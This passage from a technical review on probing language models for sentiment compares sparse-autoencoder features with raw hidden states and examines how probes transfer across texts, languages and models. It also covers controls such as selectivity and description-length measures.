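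The advantage is also smaller than their summary suggests. In a plot of toxicity detection in several languages, SAE features score 0.85 to 0.90 and hidden states 0.80 to 0.85. But their averages for the two 9-billion-parameter models, at three layers and with original or translated texts, are almost identical. At the middle layer of the base model, SAE features score 0.794 on original texts and hidden states 0.792. Over all twelve such pairs, SAE features lead by less than 0.001 on average, and hidden states are ahead in four. (These averages seem to include probes tested in a language they weren't trained on, which would explain why they are lower.)

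### SAE features in ChatGPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing also found that, without a question in the prompt, a probe on pooled SAE features did better than a raw last-token probe at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers, but not sentiment. They trained an SAE with about half a million features on ChatGPT-4o, without task-specific data. For each text, they took every feature's maximum over the tokens, and they gave the probe the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the classes.

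Tillman and Mossing tested whether the sparse autoencoder (SAE) or the pooling, which took each feature's maximum over tokens, caused the SAE probe's weak result on sentiment with few labels. Reading the SAE features at only the last token improved the result. A variant that used the encoder's output before the step that sets most features to zero did about as well as the probe on raw hidden states. They conclude that the pooling caused the loss and that SAE features aren't inherently worse for sentiment.

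That conclusion is only partly convincing, because the variant that matched the raw probe is itself a raw linear probe. Before the zeroing step, the encoder's output is $Wh + c$, where the matrix $W$ and the constants $c$ are fixed. A probe with weights $w$ on it computes

$$w \cdot (Wh + c) = (W^\top w)\cdot h + w \cdot c$$

which is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ plus a constant. Selecting 1,000 features limits which weighted sums are possible, and the penalty on large weights acts differently. Otherwise nothing separates the two probes. Their similar scores confirm that this part of the encoder preserves sentiment, but they don't show that a sparse code does.

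On the other three tasks, the SAE's advantage may again come from reading more tokens. Tillman and Mossing tried taking the maximum over raw entries, which lowered performance. But they didn't try learned attention, which eliminated more than half of the SAE wins when Kantamneni and colleagues used it as a baseline.

### Massive activations and a fairer comparison

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, gave SAE probes and raw probes the same average over tokens. The paper is mainly about a flaw in how researchers train and judge SAEs. In many language models, a few entries of the hidden state have enormous values at a few tokens, often including the first one. These massive activations help the model direct its attention, and they can make a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), account for nearly all the variation in the hidden states.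 In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

An SAE trained to rebuild such states can look much better than it is. If PC1 makes up a share $w_1$ of the variance, the share of all variance that the SAE fails to explain is

$$w_1\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

where each $U$ is the unexplained share within that part. With $w_1$ near 1 and PC1 rebuilt almost perfectly, the total stays close to zero whatever happens to the rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. That is where one would expect to find most information about a review.

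SAEs from different training runs also use different features to rebuild PC1. Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, subtracts each state's PC1 component before the state enters the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside PC1 by a third in Qwen and by between 1% and 5% in the other models.

To see whether this matters for classification, they trained five standard and five modified SAEs on each of eight models and fitted logistic regressions on the features. They used up to 2,000 training texts and 500 test texts per class, and they picked features by how informative each one's firing was about the label. With 20 features, averaged over at most the first 64 tokens, the accuracies on the two sentiment datasets were as follows (standard / modified SAE, in percent):

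| Model | SST-2 | Amazon Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.78 / 79.22 | 79.58 / 80.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 78.12 / 78.35 | 79.76 / 80.62 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 85.69 / 85.41 | 86.60 / 86.96 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 87.82 / 87.64 | 86.98 / 88.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.71 / 88.19 | 85.06 / 86.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.83 / 90.05 | 88.80 / 89.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.50 / 90.60 | 89.56 / 89.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.19 / 90.02 | 89.64 / 89.76 |

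So twenty features are enough for about 90% accuracy in the best models. The modification makes little difference. On SST-2 it helps in four models and hurts in four. On Amazon Polarity it helps in all eight, by 0.8 points on average, but if the models were tested on the same reviews, the eight results aren't independent.

The results for other numbers of features and for the final token are averages over four tasks: the two sentiment datasets, the Emotion dataset (six classes) and AG News (four news topics).

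| Model | Mean, 1 feature | Mean, 20 features | Mean, 100 features | Final token, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 / 56.6 | 75.1 / 74.8 | 79.0 / 79.1 | 63.5 / 63.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 55.6 / 55.5 | 73.7 / 74.2 | 77.8 / 78.2 | 55.9 / 61.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 / 58.2 | 78.8 / 79.7 | 82.6 / 83.0 | 65.1 / 64.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 59.7 / 59.1 | 79.0 / 79.3 | 83.0 / 83.4 | 66.4 / 66.9 |
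| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 / 60.0 | 78.9 / 79.3 | 82.0 / 82.9 | 67.7 / 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 / 58.8 | 79.4 / 79.3 | 83.3 / 82.9 | 71.2 / 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2 / 58.5 | 80.5 / 80.8 | 83.9 / 84.3 | 71.5 / 71.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 / 60.8 | 79.8 / 80.1 | 83.9 / 83.9 | 69.1 / 68.8 |

The baselines are averages over the same four tasks, and all of them use means over the first 64 tokens:

| Model | Full raw state | Raw state without PC1 | PC1 alone | 20 random SAE features |
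|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.02 | 80.04 | 38.19 | 47.78 / 48.60 |
| Pythia-160M | 79.19 | 79.24 | 38.57 | 48.03 / 48.25 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83.89 | 83.87 | 38.71 | 46.79 / 47.76 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 85.98 | 85.97 | 39.66 | 45.70 / 45.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.20 | 86.27 | 38.72 | 46.65 / 46.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.41 | 86.40 | 38.38 | 45.54 / 46.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.04 | 86.04 | 39.66 | 48.25 / 47.00 |
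| Gemma-2-9B | 86.40 | 86.57 | 39.75 | 47.07 / 46.24 |

Probes on the raw hidden state beat probes on standard SAE features in every model, by 4.9 to 7.3 points when the SAE probes use 20 features and by 1.0 to 4.2 points when they use 100. This is the best available evidence that the raw state keeps its lead when both probes read the same tokens. However, the SAEs were small, with 3,072 to 16,384 features, and were trained on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, so a dictionary trained on more varied text might do better on reviews. Nobody tested the full dictionary, which Gallifant and colleagues recommend using.

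The average score for a single feature is a poor measure of how well it detects sentiment. One feature can hardly separate six emotions or four topics, so those two tasks lower the average even when the feature tracks praise well.

PC1 alone is about as accurate as always predicting the same class. That baseline would be right half the time on the sentiment datasets, a quarter of the time on AG News and at most about a third of the time on Emotion, for an average of just under 40%. Removing PC1 from the raw state changes accuracy by less than 0.2 points. A direction can therefore dominate the variance of the hidden states and still contain almost no information useful for classification, which is a good reason not to look for sentiment in these layers with an unsupervised method such as PCA.

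Random features do better than PC1 but about 30 points worse than selected ones, so accuracy depends on which 20 features are used. This baseline doesn't show that SAE features are a better basis than the alternatives. Testing that would require selecting 20 neurons or 20 raw hidden-state entries by the same method and comparing the accuracies.

### Why final-token reading is hard on sparse features

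With 20 features, probes on the final token score 8 to 18 points lower than probes on the mean over tokens. Position alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, at least on the sentiment tasks, because pooling raw states in Di Palma and colleagues' tests of Llama models gained at most 2 points on single film-review sentences and 4 on IMDb.

Sparsity probably explains much of the rest. At most 64 of an SAE's thousands of features are active at any one token, so most of the 20 chosen features will be zero there. Suppose a useful feature is active at 5% of the tokens in the kind of review it indicates, independently at each token. It has a 5% chance of being active at the final token but a 96% chance of being active at least once in 64 tokens. The raw state at the final token is not sparse in this way. This would also explain why pooling helped SAE features but not raw states in several of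 Tillman and Mossing's tests.

Delisle and Tan didn't run a raw probe at the final token, so their experiment can't show how much of the loss comes from position and how much from basis. It also can't isolate the loss for sentiment, because Emotion may account for a large part of the total. The modified SAE raised the final-token average by 5.9 points in Pythia-160M and 2.2 in Qwen, but changed it by less than one point in the other six models.

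Averaging raw states carries a different risk, which comes from massive activations. In Llama-3.1-8B these occur almost entirely at the first position, and leaving that position out reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. Suppose the first token has a component of 1,000 along PC1 and the other tokens have none. The average is then 50 for a 20-token text and 10 for a 100-token text, so PC1 mostly measures length. Scores didn't change when PC1 was removed, which suggests that logistic regression can correct for this. A mean-difference direction can't correct for it, so it will point partly along PC1 if positive reviews happen to be a little shorter in the training data. Leaving the first token out of the average is an easy precaution in such a model.

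### Using SAE features to find faulty data

An SAE can still be useful when it doesn't improve a probe's accuracy. It learns its features without labels, and many of them come with descriptions, so a researcher can use the features to check whether the labels are right.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on CoLA, a set of sentences that experts labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature in their largest dictionary responded to ungrammatical text, with an AUROC of 0.76. Many of the sentences that activated it despite a "grammatical" label seemed mislabeled, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The researchers then used three language models to classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the label for 25% of them. Some of these differences are probably model errors, since human judges in an earlier check disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

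On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the majority more often than a 128-feature SAE probe, which did considerably better than logistic regression on the raw state. All three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the feature isn't better at classifying grammar overall. At equal overall accuracy, a classifier that is 15 points better on the disputed quarter of the sentences must be 5 points worse on the rest. The feature is useful for checking labels because its mistakes differ from those in the labels, whereas a probe with thousands of trained weights can learn to reproduce the annotators' errors.

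SAE features also exposed shortcuts in other datasets. In a task that involved distinguishing ChatGPT's texts from human ones, a feature with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, which is a serious problem for a probe that reads the last token. The same feature performed best in three news-topic tasks, with an AUROC of about 0.99 in each. It also separated short texts from long ones perfectly in another task, so Kantamneni and colleagues attributed its success to text length.

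A raw probe can reveal such faults too. Subhash and Josh ran the logistic regression for AI-written text over more than two million tokens of general text, and its highest scores were also on punctuation. Logistic regression on CoLA also found mislabelled sentences. But they found the work considerably easier with SAE features, because the public website Neuronpedia already lists descriptions and examples of them. They also expect the raw method to miss a shortcut that is only the second or third strongest signal, because a single probe direction mixes all the signals together.

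The same check would suit sentiment data. A researcher could read the five-star reviews that most strongly activate a complaint feature, looking for misclicks, sarcasm or reviews that praise the product but complain about the delivery. The feature should come from a published dictionary so others can repeat the check. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, only 44% to 68% of a dictionary's features had a close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, and the modified training barely changed this.

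## Does a sentiment probe work on other texts, tasks, languages and models?

A probe transferred from one language model to another still ranks most pairs of reviews correctly, and a sentiment direction fitted on a few dozen adjectives has a clear effect on real film reviews. Most of the direct evidence on new domains and languages comes from other tasks, such as detecting toxic messages, so it is still unclear how much worse a sentiment probe performs on them.

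A probe can face four kinds of change:

- Another dataset of the same kind, such as IMDb reviews after training on Rotten Tomatoes excerpts.
- Another domain or text length, such as tweets or financial news after film reviews.
- Another language.
- Another model, whose hidden states have different coordinates and often a different number of entries.

Researchers can test a sentiment probe on new texts with the same model by applying its existing weights to the new hidden states. Those weights don't fit a different model's hidden states, so researchers have to translate them first.

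### Why accuracy can collapse while the ranking survives

A new domain may shift every hidden state by roughly the same vector $\delta$, for instance because all the new texts are about kitchen appliances. The probe's score then becomes

$$w \cdot (h + \delta) + b = s + w \cdot \delta$$

As in the six-review example at the start, a constant shift leaves the AUROC unchanged but puts the threshold in the wrong place. To see how quickly accuracy falls, suppose positive reviews score 1.5 on average and negative ones −1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class and equal numbers of both. If all scores rise by $c$ and are normally distributed, accuracy is

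$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(1.5 - c) + \Phi(1.5 + c)\right]$$

| Shift $c$ | AUROC | Accuracy with the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 53% |

With a shift of 2, the probe classifies 69% of negative reviews as positive and almost no positive reviews as negative. Correcting a single number would raise accuracy from 65% back to the original 93%, although the 65% alone looks like failed transfer.

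Ten labelled texts per class from the new domain are enough for this correction. The midpoint between the two class averages then has a standard error of 0.22, and an error of that size lowers accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Without labels, one could subtract the average score of the new texts, but that works only if positive and negative texts are equally common. If 80% of the new reviews are positive, the average is 0.9 above the right threshold and accuracy is 78%, slightly below the 80% from calling every review positive.

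The ranking stays the same only if all the texts' scores shift by the same amount. If half of the new reviews come from a site with no shift and half from a site with a shift of 2, AUROC over the mixture drops to 0.93, even though it is still 0.98 within each site.

Text length can also shift a probe's score, by an amount that depends on how the probe combines token scores. If token scores were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest would average about 1.9 in a 20-token text, 2.5 in a 100-token text and 3.0 in a 400-token text. A probe that takes the maximum score therefore drifts towards "positive" as texts get longer. Sums over tokens grow even faster, but the mean doesn't drift in this way.

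### When the new dataset defines "negative" differently

A probe can also appear to fail because the labels mean something different in the new data. *LiSeCo* (2024), a paper on controlling generated text, combines tweets with Yelp, Amazon and IMDb reviews under two labels, "negative" and "not negative". It counts neutral tweets as not negative but leaves out three-star reviews, their nearest equivalent on Yelp and Amazon.

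In the example above, suppose that neutral tweets score 0 on average and make up half of the tweets that aren't negative. A probe trained on reviews would then misclassify half of the neutral tweets. It would measure sentiment exactly as well as before, but its AUROC would also fall from 0.98 to 0.92, because neutral tweets are harder than positive ones to distinguish from negative ones.

It helps to compare a transferred probe with one trained on the new data, because the newly trained probe may also do worse than the original did on its own texts. Sadeghi and Becker usually fitted their directions to reviews of up to 120 words. When they refitted them to the first 24 words of each review plus "Overall, the experience was", AUROC fell by 0.014 to 0.025 across their three models. A probe transferred from the long texts to the short ones would very likely have a similar loss.

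Di Palma and colleagues report accuracies only for probes trained and tested on the same dataset, although their three sets of film reviews of different lengths would suit a cross-dataset test.

### From toy reviews to real sentences

Tigges and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a sentiment direction works on new text. In the swapping experiment on Pythia-1.4b described earlier, they fitted directions to toy film reviews and used them on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Besides counting flipped answers, they measured the average change in the logit difference, which gives credit for changes too small to flip the answer:

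| Method | Toy reviews | Treebank phrases | Share of the effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 109.8% | 47.0% | 43% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 110.2% | 35.9% | 33% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 30.8% | 43% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 27.5% | 37% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 22.1% | 33% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 17.8% | 28% |
| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.1% | – |

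Every method loses more than half of its effect, but all of them still have a far larger effect than a random direction. Logistic regression keeps the same share of its effect as DAS, so its direction seems to transfer just as well, and DAS flips three times as many Treebank answers mainly because its effect was larger to begin with. A 31% change in the logit difference will rarely reverse an answer.

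The loss may come from differences in word position rather than from the directions. In the toy reviews, the emotional words always appear in the same places, but real phrases can express an opinion anywhere. The researchers paired phrases of equal token length to make the positions more similar, but this can't align them fully. They also dropped the 17% of phrases that the model misclassified, which probably made the test easier.

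The toy directions usually had their largest effect on Treebank phrases near the middle of the model. Tigges and colleagues speculate that the middle layers hold a more abstract form of sentiment. A direction that only encoded which words are positive might work best in the first or last layer instead. The depth curves for ordinary probes also peak near the middle, which fits their hypothesis.

These tests measure a direction's influence on the model's answer, but a direction can influence the answer without measuring sentiment accurately. The main test of how well the directions measure sentiment used the most extreme tokens from web pages, so it doesn't show how well they would classify whole reviews. Tigges and colleagues also leave open whether they found one universal sentiment direction or only the main component shared by several more specific ones. If the model uses different specific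 directions for different kinds of text, a probe fitted to one kind would lose accuracy on the others.

### SAE probes on shifted text

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes on SAE features cope better with changed text than probes on raw hidden states. One might expect them to, since a feature that represents a concept should remain valid wherever the concept appears. They trained probes in Gemma-2-9B on eight ordinary datasets and tested each on 300 altered examples:

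- For judging grammar and for judging whether a sentence answers a question, they used more extreme versions of the tasks from GLUE-X, an existing collection.
- For detecting the phrases "living room", "social security" and "control group", they changed the language of the texts.
- For judging whether a historical figure was male, American or a politician, they altered the way the names were written or used cartoon characters instead.

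None of the eight tasks involves sentiment. All probes read the last token, and the SAE probes used a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Validation data from the original distribution can't show which probe will do better on altered text, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations. The SAE probe might rely on irrelevant features that happened to predict the label in the training data, or on relevant features that stop working on the new text. To distinguish between these, they took the eight strongest features for each of three tasks and had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance. They then retrained the probe on fewer and fewer features, dropping the least relevant first.

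Pruning from eight features to one raised AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the question task. With 300 examples, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.026, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. For the politician task, the paper reports an increase of 0.077 after pruning but concludes that the task needs all eight features, so AUROC probably fell by that amount.

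Pruning recovered only a small part of the loss, which suggests the second explanation. A clear example is the "living room" feature that failed in French, which was more active on the English phrase than on any of its translations into 15 languages.

A raw probe is less likely to depend on one such narrow feature because it can combine many weak signals, some of which may still indicate sentiment after the change.

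### New combinations of familiar concepts

A linear probe on raw hidden states can also fail, even when every concept in the new text appeared in the probe's training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, assuming that a hidden state is a sum of directions, one for each concept present in the text. Any label that is linear in the concepts is also linear in the hidden state if the directions are linearly independent and there are no more concepts than dimensions. With more concepts than dimensions, such a label may not be linear in the hidden state.

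For example, suppose a model's hidden state has only two entries to represent three concepts: praise at (1, 0), talk of acting at (0.6, 0.8) and talk of plot at (0.6, −0.8). If each training text contains only one of these concepts, a probe can detect praise perfectly by checking whether the first entry exceeds 0.8. But a new text that discusses both acting and plot without praising either has the sum of their vectors, (1.2, 0), as its hidden state, so the probe wrongly detects praise.

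Retraining a linear probe wouldn't help. A text with only praise, at (1, 0), lies on the line between a text with none of the three concepts, at (0, 0), and the new text, at (1.2, 0), so no straight boundary can separate it from both.

SAEs have the same problem. In the paper's experiments with more concepts than entries, they failed to recover the underlying concepts, while sparse coding, which searches for the best few concepts separately for each text, succeeded. It is unclear whether this matters for sentiment in a real model, because nobody knows how many concepts such a model represents or how much their directions overlap. If it does, a probe may do well on film reviews and on product reviews but fail on a text that mixes the features of both.

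### Another language

There is very little evidence on whether sentiment probes work across languages. Tigges and colleagues used k-means to find a sentiment direction from 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, then applied it to the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. In layer 7 of Pythia-1.4b, the tokens with the most extreme scores look suitably positive or negative. However, the test covers only one passage and gives no accuracy figure, and the researchers warn that visualizations of this kind can mislead.

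Gallifant and colleagues ran a much larger test, but the task was to detect toxic messages. They trained classifiers on Gemma 2 features from messages in one language and tested them on messages in the same language or another. The languages included English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

Training in the target language always worked best, with an F1 above 0.99 in some English tests. Classifiers trained on English messages scored 15% to 20% lower in the other languages. Translating those messages into English didn't do better than training on the original language. The gap between target-language and English training stayed about the same with as little as a tenth of the training data, so more English examples are unlikely to close it.

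F1 depends on a threshold, so the drop in F1 could come from a worse ranking, a shifted threshold or both. The SAE features add uncertainty because the classifiers use only whether each feature's total over a message exceeds 1. If a tokenizer splits Russian into more tokens than English, the total includes more terms and can exceed 1 more easily. Reporting AUROC alongside F1 would have helped separate these effects.

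The same experiments don't clearly show which basis transfers best. Probes on the full set of SAE features reached the highest scores but varied widely, partly because they transferred poorly from German to Chinese. Probes on the last token's hidden state were more consistent. The paper makes conflicting claims about a small selection of SAE features, chosen by their average difference between classes. It states that this selection consistently lagged behind both the full set and the hidden state, but also that it had a higher average F1 than the full set.

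Results on toxicity detection may also not apply to sentiment. Insults are often single words that a model could link across languages, while a lukewarm review depends more on phrasing. Sentiment might therefore be harder to transfer across languages, but someone would need to test this on translated reviews.

### Another model

Moving a probe between models requires relating their hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B without sentiment labels from the target model. They ran 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts through each pair of models and used another 3,200 to choose the strength of a penalty on large weights. Half the texts were full sentences, and half were the same sentences cut at a word boundary so that the last token fell on the same word in both models.

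Suppose the probe comes from model A and should work in model B. The researchers fitted a linear map that predicts A's hidden state from B's:

$$h_A \approx M h_B + m$$

Putting this into A's probe score gives

$$w_A \cdot h_A \approx w_A \cdot (M h_B + m) = (M^\top w_A) \cdot h_B + w_A \cdot m$$

The probe for model B is therefore $M^\top w_A$. Although the probe moves from A to B, the map goes from B to A. For a small example, let A have two entries and B three, with

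$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_A = (2, -1)$$

and $m = 0$. The carried probe is (2, −2, 2). If B's state is (1, 0.5, 0), the map predicts (1, 1) for A, which A's probe scores as 1. The carried probe gives the same score directly, since 2 − 1 + 0 = 1.

The term $w_A \cdot m$ is constant, so it affects the threshold but not the ranking. Sadeghi and Becker report AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, so the transferred probes might still need a new threshold to classify reviews accurately.

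They measured success as the share of above-chance AUROC that the carried probe keeps:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC of the carried probe} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC of the target's own probe} - 0.5}$$

This share was between 81% and 91% in all twelve combinations of model pair and concept (sentiment or truthfulness). The sentiment pairs are listed below. The AUROCs of the carried probes are approximate because they were calculated from the rounded shares.

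| From → to | Target's own AUROC | Carried AUROC | Share kept | Share kept with a rotation only | Share kept with the wrong map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.966 | 0.91 | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.978 | 0.91 | 86% | 57% | −10% |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.981 | 0.94 | 91% | 95% | 86% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.978 | 0.93 | 91% | 76% | 17% |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.981 | 0.94 | 91% | 93% | 86% |
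| Gemma → Qwen | 0.966 | 0.92 | 91% | 93% | 85% |

The "wrong map" predicts B's state from A's and treats the probe as a change in the hidden state. This is correct for transferring a steering direction, but for probes it fails completely when the target is Gemma. In the "rotation only" column, the map can't stretch the space. This works considerably worse into Gemma but slightly better between most pairs, so the 86% to 91% isn't an upper limit on what a simple map can achieve.

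The 91% share overstates how well the probes transfer, because the target's own probes are close to perfect. Llama's own probe misorders about 2% of review pairs, while the one carried from Qwen misorders about 6%. Sadeghi and Becker also measured the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. By this measure, the carried probes keep only 65% to 79% of the separation across the twelve combinations.

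The probes work better than one would expect from the maps' accuracy. On the Yelp reviews, the maps explained only 23% to 47% of the variance in the other model's hidden states, compared with 48% to 70% on new neutral text. A probe reads a single direction, so errors orthogonal to that direction don't affect it.

The choice of direction also affects how well a probe transfers between models. Unlike the probes in the table, a mean-difference direction doesn't adjust for variation within each class. Gemma's mean-difference direction detects concepts poorly in Gemma itself, and when the researchers transferred it to the other two models as a probe, its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.58.

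The three models give only six sentiment pairs, and each model appears in four of them, so the six results are far from independent.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an even smaller loss between sizes of one model family. The probe was trained on SST-2 using the middle layer of Pythia-70m, and 2,000 pairs of unlabelled activations were enough to align that model with Pythia-410m. On Pythia-410m, the transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.885 for a probe trained directly on that model with labels. By Sadeghi and Becker's measure, that is 97% of the above-chance performance. Both models are very small and learned from the same training data, which should make their hidden states easier to align than those of Llama and Gemma.

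Gallifant and colleagues tested what they call "cross-model transfer" by training classifiers on the features of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict whether a 9-billion-parameter one would answer questions correctly. These classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained on the larger model's own features. The study didn't move a direction from one model to the other, so it doesn't show whether a probe can transfer between models.

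Transferring a probe from one model to another is rarely the most practical option, because anyone who still has the labelled reviews can run them through the new model and train a better probe directly. Transfer is useful when the labels are private or lost, or for testing whether two models represent sentiment in similar ways.

### Which positions and bases have these tests covered?

Most of the transfer tests use the last token. The table shows what the studies discussed here tested. A dash marks a combination that none of them tested.

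| Readout and basis | New kind of text | New language | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, raw state | Sentiment, from easy to hard reviews; other tasks | Toxicity and phrase detection | Sentiment |
| Single direction, at individual tokens | Sentiment, from toy reviews to real text | One French passage, without a score | – |
| Last token, SAE features | Other tasks | Phrase detection | – |
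| All tokens, SAE features | – | Toxicity | – |
| Mean or learned attention, raw state | – | – | – |
| Individual neurons | – | – | – |

The easy-to-hard result comes from Mallen and colleagues' fine-tuned models. When Tillman and Mossing tested prompted probes on new data, they used only moderation tasks.

A direction fitted at one token also works less well on other tokens of the same text. When Sadeghi and Becker took the maximum over all tokens, using sentiment directions fitted at the last token, AUROC fell by 0.043 in Llama, 0.078 in Qwen and 0.054 in Gemma. When they instead refitted the directions to the average hidden state, AUROC was 0.006 to 0.015 higher than at the last token, but these gains weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

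The missing comparison for sentiment would take little compute. One could train last-token and mean-pooled probes on SST-2, each with raw states and with SAE features, and test all four on IMDb, Yelp and tweets. Reporting AUROC, accuracy with the old threshold and accuracy with a refitted threshold would show whether a probe ranks the new texts poorly or only needs a different threshold. A probe trained on each target dataset would show how well a probe can do there.

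## How can one tell that a probe reads sentiment and not something correlated with it?

A good case that a probe reads sentiment needs several controls, because each one excludes only one or two alternatives, such as topic, length or the presence of certain words. Of the controls that are easy to run, the most useful is a word-count classifier trained on the same texts. In one recent ten-emotion task, word counts reached 54.6% accuracy and the best probe reached 63.6%, so chance accuracy, 10%, was much too low a baseline.

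The table shows how probes that rely on different signals should perform on four kinds of test, assuming each signal predicts the label in the training data.

| What the probe relies on | Ordinary test set | Small edits that reverse sentiment | Texts without emotion words | Classes balanced by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Emotional words | Passes | Usually passes | Fails | Passes |
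| Topic | Passes | Fails | May pass | May pass |
| Length | Passes | Fails | May pass | Fails |

### Random labels and selectivity

A probe has trained weights of its own, so it might learn a task by itself instead of detecting something that the model has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with tasks that label individual words, such as naming their part of speech. In the control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Selectivity is

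$$\text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a linear probe scores 94% on the real task and 62% on the control task, while a large neural network probe scores 95% and 91%. The linear probe has a selectivity of 32 points and the network only 4. The network's slightly higher accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model, because the network can learn almost any labels.

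This design needs units that recur in the test set, as words do. Whole reviews don't recur, so no probe can predict randomly assigned labels for new reviews. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) shuffled the labels in their ten-emotion task, and accuracy fell to 10.6%. That confirms that guessing scores about 10% in their setup, but it doesn't measure selectivity.

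A closer equivalent for reviews would be a fake sentiment lexicon, made by splitting common adjectives into two lists at random. Each review's label would be the list that more of its adjectives come from. If a probe learns these labels almost as well as real sentiment, it has enough capacity to learn an arbitrary word list.

The main objection to selectivity is that it doesn't detect correlated signals, so a probe that relies entirely on topic could have high selectivity. It also has no natural threshold, and a stronger penalty on the probe's weights can raise it. Finally, it depends on how clearly the hidden states identify individual words. A layer that represents both words and sentiment well can have lower selectivity than a later layer that represents sentiment equally well but no longer identifies the words.

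Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs one bit per label if there are two classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, where a label costs

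$$-\log_2 p(y \mid h)$$

bits, with $p$ the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The example below compares two layers on 1,000 labels, with made-up costs:

| Labels sent | Cost per label, layer A | Cost per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 100 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Next 200 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Last 600 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total bits | 420 | 510 |

The probes perform equally well by the end, but the one on layer A needs fewer examples to get there, which a single accuracy figure would not show. However, the total code length depends on the block sizes, and a feature that merely correlates with sentiment, such as text length, shortens the code just as sentiment itself would.

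Comparing a probe with random directions is a simpler control, but the baseline depends on whether the probe is trained. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), untrained random directions had an AUROC of about 0.51 on SST-2. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) instead trained logistic regressions on hidden states projected onto random seven-dimensional subspaces. In two Qwen2.5 models, these probes had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75 on tweets and 0.70 and 0.68 on SST-2. A trained probe on a few chosen features therefore has to beat an AUROC of about 0.7, not 0.5, to show that the choice of features matters.

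The eight emotion directions that Khan and colleagues tested easily passed this bar on tweets, with an AUROC of 0.96 in both models. On SST-2, they reached 0.90 and 0.87, while the full hidden state reached 0.96 and 0.97. This gap is larger than the one on tweets, possibly because film criticism such as "the plot is thin" is negative without expressing much emotion.

### Word counts and untrained models

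A bag-of-words classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. Mean pooling over a model's starting vectors does almost the same thing. If word $v$ appears $c_v$ times in a text of $T$ tokens and has the starting vector $E_v$, then, leaving out any position information, a linear probe computes

$$w \cdot \bar h + b = \frac{1}{T} \sum_v c_v\,(w \cdot E_v) + b$$

Each word adds a fixed score, $w \cdot E_v$, every time it appears. The main difference from an ordinary word count is that words with similar vectors get similar scores, so the probe can handle "thankful" even if only "grateful" appeared in the training data.

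Bollepally and colleagues measured how much the layers add to this. They took 4,000 short descriptions of situations from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional experiences, with 400 for each of ten emotions. They averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct over the tokens, trained logistic regressions on 80% of the descriptions and tested them on the other 20%:

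| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the starting vectors | 54.5% |
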